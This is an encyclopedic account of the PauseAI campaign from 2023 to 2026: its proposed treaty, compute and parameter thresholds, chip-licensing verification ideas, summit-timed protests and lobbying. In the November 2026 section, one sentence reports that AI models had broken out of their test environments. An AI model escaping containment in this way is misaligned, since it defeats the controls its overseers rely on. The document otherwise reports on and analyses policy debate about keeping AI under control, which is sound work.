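# PauseAI: its demands, strategy and international protests, 2023 to 2025

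## How PauseAI began and the treaty it asks for

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to sign a treaty halting the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. The pause would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. It has since grown from a few volunteers into a network of national chapters that protest, lobby and campaign against AI companies. A treaty is still its central demand.

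### Founding and first protest

In March 2023 the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause.

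Meindertsma was 31 and ran a software firm. His concern about AI went back to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* deals with machines that far exceed human ability and might escape human control. By 2023 he thought that research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was falling behind advances in what the systems could do, and that human extinction within a short time was a real possibility. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger.

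A handful of people held the first protest outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels on 23 May 2023. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) said it chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. It argued that such a race rewards companies for capability and not for safety. It called on governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were prepared.

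In its press release for that day, PauseAI already gave the reasoning behind the treaty it later proposed. It argued that companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. Governments also had reasons not to go first, so the pause had to be international, and countries could agree on one at a summit. The first AI summit was held at Bletchley Park in England that November, but neither it nor its successors have produced anything legally binding.

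PauseAI disagreed with the open letter about how long the pause should last. In *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, a page of replies to critics, the group stresses that it wants a pause with no fixed end, not a six-month one. Training would resume only after a broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) safely.

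### What the treaty would contain

PauseAI occasionally revises the proposal on its website. The version of 4 February 2025 first calls for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons (PauseAI, 2025). The new agency would approve training runs (the computations that produce models from data) above a certain size, and each deployment of a model after testers had tried to provoke harmful behaviour from it. It would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. Its approval powers would go beyond those of the IAEA, which leaves the licensing of nuclear reactors to national regulators.

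The core of the treaty is a ban on training general AI systems unless their safety can be guaranteed. A system falls under the ban if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation;
- its developers can expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school to professional level.

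The treaty would not restrict narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Inspectors would monitor the training runs that go ahead. PauseAI accepts that if alignment proves unsolvable, nobody should ever train the systems the treaty restricts. Even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because the group considers it too powerful for one company or country.

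The same proposal also sets a much lower threshold, suggesting that the agency's approval be required for training runs above, for example, 1 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 exceeded that size in 2019. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (fragments of words) would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, some 1,700 times less than the ban's compute limit. The sensible reading is that developers would need a license above the lower threshold and face a near-prohibition above the higher one, but PauseAI does not explain how the two rules fit together. It also does not limit the licensing rule to general systems, so taken literally, the rule would require approval for a large medical model as well.

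Checking whether a country was complying with the treaty would depend on hardware. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* points out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips at about $10,000 each, or $250 million worth. Few companies can supply such equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, the German firm Zeiss makes their optics, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures roughly 90% of advanced chips. Governments could put pressure on any of these firms.

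The team then goes through ten ways to detect a forbidden training run, all from an existing paper on verification, and gives the weakness of each:

- Satellites and infrared cameras can find data centres, though not well-camouflaged or underground ones.
- Power consumption gives large sites away unless other heavy industry masks it.
- Customs records and financial transactions show who is buying chips, but customs records help less with a country that makes its own.
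- Whistleblowers need access to the secret and protection when they speak.
- Inspectors can visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers, provided that the host country lets them in.
- The chips themselves can report their location or their use, until somebody tampers with the firmware.

The most concrete proposal is to build licensing into the chips. New firmware would stop a chip after a set number of cycles unless its owner held a licence, and a public authority would keep the cryptographic keys. PauseAI cites an estimate that this could work within a year. China is the weak point in these proposals. Its chipmaker SMIC cannot buy ASML's best machines, but PauseAI says it still produces AI chips about three years behind the leaders, many of them defective.

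Tracking chips works only while training is expensive. PauseAI expects that a potentially superintelligent model will eventually cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware, so it suggests two further limits. Governments would restrict the publication of algorithms that make training or running models much more efficient, such as the Transformer, the design behind virtually all recent progress. They would also restrict improvements in computing hardware, including lithography, chip design, photonic chips and quantum computers. These are the most far-reaching parts of the proposal because they would affect ordinary computer science and the whole chip industry, and PauseAI says only that "we should consider" them. To slow the industry in the meantime, it proposes two smaller measures, a ban on training with copyrighted material and liability for developers whose models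 are used to commit crimes.

### How the proposal changed

Four months separate the February 2025 version from the one that PauseAI (2024) dated 9 October 2024. Most of the wording is the same. The differences are these:

| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline demand | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems |
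| Size limits | 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP | Unchanged |
| Capability test | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Expected to exceed 86% on MMLU |
| Route to a treaty | A summit, then signature by all UN member states | A new, faster process that no single country can veto |

The new headline kept almost exactly the same capability test, though it looks softer. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so the change only removed the name of a product that was going out of date.

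The change in how PauseAI wanted to reach a treaty matters more. A treaty that every UN member must sign gives each of them a veto, and the group had seen summits pass without a binding result. It now wanted a process centred on the United States and China that would not take the usual years. It still wanted "buy-in from all countries" but did not explain how to get it without letting a reluctant country delay the treaty. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a process without vetoes could bring the treaty into force over a country's objection, but that country would remain free to train AI models.

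A newer version of the text, dated 5 April 2026, names the body the AI Safety Agency and adds a different kind of veto (PauseAI, 2026). A large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, because they disliked the instructions or values its makers had given it. The focus has moved from preventing accidents to deciding who controls the system.

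The wording of the demand has changed too. In January 2026 PauseAI Germany called for a ban under international law on developing superintelligence, in an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists titled *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026). The ban would end only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public approval. The German chapter still asks for thresholds but names no figures. On its website, under the heading *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, it points to a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, as one possible treaty. In practice, a ban on superintelligence may be nearly as broad as a ban on anything beyond GPT-4, because nobody can tell beforehand which large training run will produce a superintelligence, and a cautious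 agency would have to stop them all.

### The thresholds applied to a real model

Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, shows how the conditions work. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the two and then multiplies by six. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication, one addition), and the correction that follows takes about twice as many again:

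6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's training run used nearly four times the treaty's compute limit, though the model had only 40% of the parameters allowed. Exceeding one limit is enough, so the treaty would have forbidden the run unless Meta could guarantee the model's safety.

The capability test gives a less clear answer, because the same model can fall on either side of the 86% threshold depending on when and how it is tested. Meta reported that the model scored 85.2% on MMLU straight after its main training, 87.3% after further training to follow instructions, and 88.6% when it could reason step by step before answering. The test also has to rely on a forecast, because the decision comes before the training run, and PauseAI admits in its replies to critics that capabilities are hard to predict before training. By late 2026, a score of 86% is no longer much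 help in judging whether a model is near the frontier.

### Objections to a pause

Even people who fear AI disagree about pausing it. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause meant, whether it was possible, or whether it would help.

One worry about a pause is that if one country stops and the others continue, the first superhuman system may come from whoever was least willing to cooperate. PauseAI shares this worry and calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by continuing, though all would be better off if all stopped. It therefore argues for a treaty enforced by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force.

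The group is less consistent about what a single country should do in the meantime. The proposal says that individual countries, especially the United States, can and should pause now. *Building the Pause Button* predicts that no single country will manage to. *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough to stop frontier AI development, since China was far behind and could join later. That last claim depends entirely on the size of the American lead. It is also hard to reconcile with the group's warning that a national pause could let worse actors get ahead.

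PauseAI cites precedents to argue that a treaty is realistic. Under the Montreal Protocol, 197 countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and emissions fell by more than 99%. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning was never binding, yet about 60 countries have banned cloning wholly or in part and no verified case has occurred. Chatham House, a London think tank, is much more doubtful about a treaty on AI. Its analysts argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification. They think lasting rules may come only after a crisis. PauseAI partly agrees, and tells supporters to be ready to guide politicians if a "warning shot" happens. The precedents show that nearly universal bans are possible, but none involved the two strongest powers giving up a technology that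 both consider decisive for their position.

A second criticism is that governments might design a pause badly. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and on companies' own safety policies, describes a ban that covers large training runs but not algorithms, hardware or later refinement of models. Those would keep improving, and when the ban ended, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose's calculation for hardware. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and all of that growth would become available on the day the pause ended.

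PauseAI replies that it would also pause the relevant hardware research, and that the pause should end only when there is proof of safety, not on a set date. Requiring proof is a good answer as long as governments keep the pause in place until then. Pausing hardware research depends on long-term measures that the proposal only suggests considering. A weak compromise is perhaps the most likely outcome of any negotiation, and PauseAI concedes that one could be worse than no pause. Its remedy is to be clear and consistent about what it wants, but this gives it little control over what governments agree to. One commenter on *Is pausing AI possible?*, an essay in favour of a global pause, feared that responsible laboratories would obey the spirit of a carelessly written law while the least responsible one found the loopholes.

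A growing share of AI progress comes from outside the big training run. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved on earlier models partly by spending more computation on each answer, which the six-times formula does not count. PauseAI would also pause the relevant runtime improvements, but acknowledges that software is harder to trace than hardware. Licensed chips might help, since a limit on cycles applies whether a chip is training a model or running one. But the agency would then be supervising everyday use of AI as well as a few enormous projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, has the same difficulty. It argues that the agreement would work with today's technology, but that new methods of development would weaken it.

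Small, efficient models are the hardest case for these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, two months before PauseAI's revision. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the compute limit. V3 is also under the parameter limit, yet it scored 88.5% on MMLU. Only the capability test covers it, and PauseAI says it added the test for such models. Because that test requires a forecast, the main safeguard would be the low licensing level. Developers would have to apply for every run above 1 billion parameters, so the agency would know about a model like V3 beforehand.

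Other campaigners have lowered the limit. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, published alongside a book on the dangers of superintelligence, would ban training from 10^24 FLOP and later refinement from 10^23, and would exempt only runs below 10^22 from oversight. V3 would have been illegal under it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites PauseAI's proposal, makes a milder recommendation, which is to let training proceed unless an authority orders a pause, as it may do above a compute threshold. PauseAI's treaty would halt training unless somebody can guarantee that it is safe.

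### The slowdown proposals of November 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help the industry slow down, after models had broken out of their test environments, according to Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). PauseAI was still demanding an international treaty. Boero (2026) reports in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* that its French chapter, Pause IA, called a march for a treaty through Paris on 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one.

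Three prominent calls for restraint came on 30 November. There is no evidence that the group influenced any of them, and each differs significantly from the treaty PauseAI asks for.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. This is a halt to a frontier training run, which no government has ever ordered, but it is short, covers one company, and lets Anthropic decide when to resume. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is roughly what PauseAI's argument about pausing alone would predict. The campaign site *Do not accept* accuses Anthropic of dropping, earlier in 2026,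 a commitment to pause development that it could not make safe, on the grounds that pausing made no sense while rivals raced ahead.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman tried to address that problem of rivals. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they proposed that laboratories agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which is close to what PauseAI says about alignment proving unsolvable. But the parties would be companies, the proposal includes no agency to oversee them, and the limits would start above human ability rather than at the level of GPT-4. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. Within days, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan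 objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The same objection applies to PauseAI's threshold of 86% on MMLU.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was the only one of the three to address governments. In a statement from his office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". PauseAI has asked for states to reach an agreement at a summit since its first protest in Brussels. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not a halt to training.

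## Protests timed to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits

PauseAI cannot negotiate a treaty itself, so from 2023 to 2025 it timed its international protests to the AI summits, where governments might begin negotiating one. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* argues that governments have to meet in person to negotiate treaties, so a summit is the only way to get a true international pause.

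PauseAI cites the Stockholm Convention of 2001 as a model, along with the Montreal Protocol. Scientists had warned that pollutants such as PCBs and the insecticide DDT travel long distances through air and water, and governments agreed to ban or severely restrict them. But both treaties followed years of formal talks, and delegates already had a draft when they arrived at the final conference. No government had agreed to negotiate anything binding at an AI summit, so PauseAI had to persuade ministers to change the purpose of the meeting before it could hope for a treaty.

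PauseAI wanted its protests to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" who would attend the next summit that only they could fix the problem, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024). Organisers in New York stated nearly the same aim the following year in PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*.

### Britain's announcement in June 2023

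PauseAI's main goal at first was to get one government to host a summit. The group says Britain announced one "just 5 weeks" after the first PauseAI protest, but the dates do not fit. The UK government published *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* on 7 June 2023, 15 days after the protest in Brussels. PauseAI's list of past protests includes two slightly earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May, but both began less than three weeks before the announcement.

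The London protest was small. Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart put up a table and a banner outside DeepMind's headquarters and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Jones in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*.

The shorter gap makes it less likely that the protests caused the summit, because a government needs time to decide on such a meeting and consult its allies. The UK government also pointed to a warning from dozens of experts the week before that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It cited the G7 leaders' discussion of a shared approach in Hiroshima in May, and the prime minister Rishi Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The announcement did not mention PauseAI, but this proves little because governments rarely credit protesters. Still, the experts, allies and company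 heads had much better access to Sunak, and they are enough to explain the decision.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 100 people attended the first summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. PauseAI protested twice. It and its collaborators announced protests for 21 October at seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague and Melbourne, and called this the largest AI safety protest to date.

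The second protest took place at Bletchley Park on the summit's opening day. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) praised Britain for hosting the summit and investing £100 million in AI safety, then called for an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development. It wanted rules and hardware restrictions to apply before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. It asked companies to support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone, and told the summit's guests to put safety above economic growth.

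The government had rejected PauseAI's central demand before the protest. PauseAI quoted Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, as saying that pausing AI development "now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting.

Much of the disagreement was about how much time was left. PauseAI thought the government expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, to be many years away, and was relying on forecasts older than ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the predicted date of the first AGI had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months. A forecast that changes so quickly is a poor basis for confidence in any date, including 2026, but it does support PauseAI's narrower point that ministers should not count on having decades.

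All 28 countries at the summit and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that there were problems keeping it aligned with human intent. They also planned further summits in South Korea and France. But they accepted no binding limits, as Clifford had predicted. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* called the declaration an important first step that was "far from enough".

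### Seoul, May 2024

PauseAI suggested that delegates to the next meeting study AI safety before they came, then spend a few days on lessons that began with neural networks and went on to the alignment problem and the governance of open-source models. The delegates would then negotiate the treaty.

South Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Semafor reported that far fewer people attended than at Bletchley and saw this as a sign of waning interest in AI safety. PauseAI complained that the summit's scope had been unclear for months and that some ministers did not plan to attend.

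One aim of the protests on 13 May was therefore to get them to attend. The other was to start treaty negotiations, and the group wanted the summit's main goal to be creating an international AI safety agency like the IAEA. An early draft of the announcement by PauseAI (2024) repeated word for word the Bletchley demands to policymakers, companies and guests.

Protests took place in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway, according to the TIME article *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). DailyAI counted fourteen cities. In London, about 20 people stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". OpenAI released its GPT-4o model the same day.

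The London protesters had different reasons for coming. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, accused AI companies of mistreating their workers and stealing other people's work to train models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for freelance writing had fallen sharply since ChatGPT, though she mainly feared more dangerous future models. Complaints about jobs and copyright can bring in people who would not march over extinction risk, but they also make it easier to dismiss the group as hostile to technology. PauseAI tries to prevent such dismissals. A supporter commenting on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* objected to the label "anti-AI", writing that the group opposes AGI and that many of its members work in AI development.

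At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing their models' most serious risks before the next summit. Kim and Chan (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI* that the companies also pledged to halt their models if they could not control the most extreme risks.

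That pledge is the closest any of the summits came to a pause. But each company decides for itself which risks are too great and whether it has them under control. No authority can overrule those decisions, whereas the agency in PauseAI's proposed treaty could. PauseAI gave the commitments little weight, noting that companies had ignored earlier voluntary promises.

Governments at the Seoul summit promised less than PauseAI demanded. Ministers issued a non-binding statement, which PauseAI says 27 countries backed, and leaders issued a non-binding declaration, which CSIS says had 11 signatories.

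### The split over civil disobedience

In 2024 Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded their own group, Stop AI. Holly Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, which is legally separate from PauseAI, told Fortune (2026) that she had "kicked them out" because they were pushing for illegal civil disobedience.

Blockades and arrests can attract attention that 20 people with placards do not. But PauseAI's summit strategy relied on ministers and officials taking it seriously, and lawbreaking could have made them unwilling to listen. Activists who no longer expected anything from ministers had less reason to avoid such tactics.

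Elmore's decision also gave PauseAI some distance from later allegations against Kirchner. Fortune reported that in late 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to its San Francisco offices and murder people.

### Paris, February 2025

France had agreed to host the next major summit, planned for November 2024, but postponed it to 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety". PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of five tracks. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared worries about AI to those about the Y2K computer bug. PauseAI thought it increasingly unlikely that the summit would produce the regulation it wanted.

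The American government brought together AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union in San Francisco in November 2024. PauseAI speculated that officials had called the meeting because they were disappointed with France's plans. The group regretted that China was not a member of the new network.

PauseAI, which had called for an immediate pause at Bletchley, made milder demands for Paris. Its petition *Make AI Safety the Focus at the Paris AI Action Summit!*, started on 17 January, asked for more time for AI safety on the programme, including at least one session on treaties to reduce catastrophic risks and at least one on international bodies to enforce them. It also asked delegates to share good practice. Governments could have granted all of this without slowing down any company, which made the requests easier to accept but less valuable. The petition gathered 1,141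 signatures.

The protests ran from 7 to 11 February. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists 18 cities, mostly in Europe, with others in North America, Australia and Central Africa. Jones reported that around 20 people gathered in London's Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February to call for an "AI Pause Treaty". Miller said he wanted Britain to show international leadership on AI safety. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to the Paris summit.

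CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a meeting of more than 1,000 participants devoted largely to innovation, investment and AI adoption. The organisers did not make safety the focus. France announced over €109 billion in investment commitments, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that hasty legislation could kill AI. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

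The frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due at the Paris summit. Many of the companies had complied, according to CSIS, but none presented its framework there. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the official programme included no follow-up. The Paris summit therefore held no public review of the frameworks, which were the most concrete result of the earlier summits.

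China, France, India and the European Union signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The number of signatories varies with the date and with what is counted. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day, CSIS later counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories, including the Vatican and the African Union Commission. CSIS found that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is nearly right, though the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes "safe" in a list of desirable qualities, alongside "human-centric" and "ethical".

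A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. PauseAI could agree with that criticism, but Britain did not propose a treaty instead. The United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment. These objections were a worse sign for PauseAI, which had revised its proposal less than a week before the summit to centre on the United States and China. If Washington would not sign a short, non-binding statement, it was very unlikely to accept inspections of its data centres.

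Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end and for the work to continue through existing bodies, such as those of the UN. PauseAI had assumed in its strategy that the summits would grow into treaty negotiations.

### How large the protests were

Most of the available numbers count places, not people, and many come from PauseAI's plans.

| Summit | Announced by PauseAI | Held, according to PauseAI | Press counts |
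| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023 | 7 locations in 6 countries on 21 October; Bletchley Park on 1 November | Both dates, no turnout given | – |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | – | 13 countries | 13 countries and about 20 people in London (Gordon); 14 cities (DailyAI) |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 18 cities in 16 countries | More than for Seoul, including Kenya and DR Congo | About 20 people in London (Jones) |

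The two press counts for the Seoul summit protests can both be right only if all but one of the countries had protests in just one city each. The counts also may not be independent of the organisers, because PauseAI's list of milestones has the same total as TIME and the same six countries in the same order.

PauseAI planned protests in 18 cities for the Paris summit, though Zürich and Milan still had no details when it published the list. Protests are confirmed in London and Melbourne. According to PauseAI Australia, the Melbourne protest led one of its organisers to build up the national group. The milestones list Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo as joining the protests for the first time. The list of cities included Kinshasa but no Kenyan city, so Kenya either joined late or was included in the milestones by mistake.

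London is the only city where the press estimated turnout for two of the summit protests, at about 20 people each time. This suggests that the protests grew between 2024 and 2025 mainly by spreading to new places, though two rough estimates from one city are too few to show a trend.

### New Delhi, February 2026

For the summit in India from 16 to 20 February 2026, PauseAI ran a petition for binding safety standards and "red lines", and gave supporters in 13 countries a tool for emailing their policymakers, according to its *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). PauseAI's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) reported 1,000 signatures four days before the summit opened. By May the petition had 3,889, according to PauseAI's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*. That was more than three times as many as the Paris petition, though an unknown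 share came after the summit ended. This time the United States signed the final declaration, along with China and 90 other countries and organisations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* (2026) notes that the declaration was again voluntary.

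## Lobbying, volunteer organising and campaigns against companies

None of the AI summits turned into a treaty negotiation. PauseAI had lobbied politicians and protested at companies' offices from the start, and in 2025 and 2026 it put more of its effort into both. Its leaders did not fully explain this shift until mid-2026, after most of the campaigns described here.

### Why politicians who agree do not act

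PauseAI's theory of change, its account of how its actions should lead to a pause, starts with a politician who is already persuaded. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global (the international body that coordinates the chapters), and his colleague Matilda da Rui imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her own government is courting, and no voters write to her about AI. Fournes and da Rui think a better briefing would not persuade her to act, but six months of letters from constituents might.

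They also report that at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because politicians may also ask for public support as a polite way to put off campaigners.

Fournes and da Rui think a pause needs five things:

- a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty;
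- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying outside unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
- the capacity to turn a sudden event, such as an AI disaster, into political action.

They say PauseAI can help supply the mandate, the political will and the capacity to react. They leave elite agreement and the framework mostly to scientists and policy organisations.

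Political will looks the hardest of the three to deliver. A treaty depends above all on the United States and China. PauseAI US campaigns independently in the United States. Fournes and da Rui acknowledge that the federation has no organised presence in Asia, though PauseAI had announced a volunteer group in India in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* in November 2025.

### How a volunteer becomes active

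PauseAI found its first members through the chat platform Discord and weekly group calls. By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than the federation could take in.

The German chapter has a set way of starting local groups. A volunteer who works full-time on them finds a possible leader, plans a first event with that person, then travels to the city to help hand out flyers. The new group joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if the leader moves away. Each organiser is meant to train the next ones. Fournes and da Rui cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964, which found that all the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before.

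Chapters also try to make lobbying less daunting. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours on his first email to a politician, and when he got a meeting, the staff told him no constituent had ever raised AI with them. His chapter now shares sample emails and can send an experienced volunteer to a newcomer's first meeting. A tool called Activoice lets supporters send their representatives a personalised email in under a minute. PauseAI also offers microgrants for costs such as printing and venues, and small stipends for some volunteers, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

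The email tool only partly fits the theory behind it. Fournes and da Rui borrow the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A one-minute email adds to the numbers but shows very little commitment. Meetings show more, though their effect is hard to measure. At its 2026 conference in Washington, PauseAI US booked at least 60 participants into meetings with congressional offices. One participant found it hard to tell how the meetings had gone, because staffers are polite to everyone.

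### The protest at OpenAI, February 2024

Dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Holly Elmore organised the protest for PauseAI's American branch with Sam Kirchner, who then led a group called No AGI. They urged employees to stop working on advanced AI and demanded that OpenAI drop the Pentagon as a client. OpenAI had recently removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.

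OpenAI had changed only its usage policy, which governs its public services, but Elmore's press release originally accused the company of changing its charter, which states its mission. She corrected the word where she could find it and added a note to the event page.

Mikhail Samin, who attended, thought the corrected text was still misleading. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024; "EA" is short for effective altruist), he pointed out that the Pentagon work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing veteran suicide. The policy still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop weapons. According to Samin, three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because they thought OpenAI was helping with military uses of AI. He had warned Elmore in January that readers might get this impression.

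Elmore replied that she had not expected people to assume the work involved combat or weapons, and that she had probably been too close to the issue to see how a newcomer would read it. Her explanation is believable, but most readers would make that assumption about a protest against "military clients", and one more sentence on the event page would have prevented it. The demand was meant as a topical addition to PauseAI's permanent demand for a pause.

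### The campaign against Google DeepMind

PauseAI held its first conference, PauseCon, in London in June 2025. About 60 volunteers from around the world came for training in organising and communication. On 30 June the group demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's offices. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls this the group's biggest protest yet. Transformer later put the attendance at a few dozen, so the protest may have drawn few people beyond those at the conference.

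The protesters wanted Google to keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, which it had signed. DeepMind's general counsel praised the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* quotes the two relevant ones. Under commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

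Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models. A Google manager explained that the release was "experimental", but according to TIME the company had opened it to all its free users within days. Google published a brief report 22 days after the release, and on 28 April it added a longer one that mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had been involved.

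Google finally told TIME in August that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it. AISI therefore could not check the model for dangerous capabilities before the public could use it.

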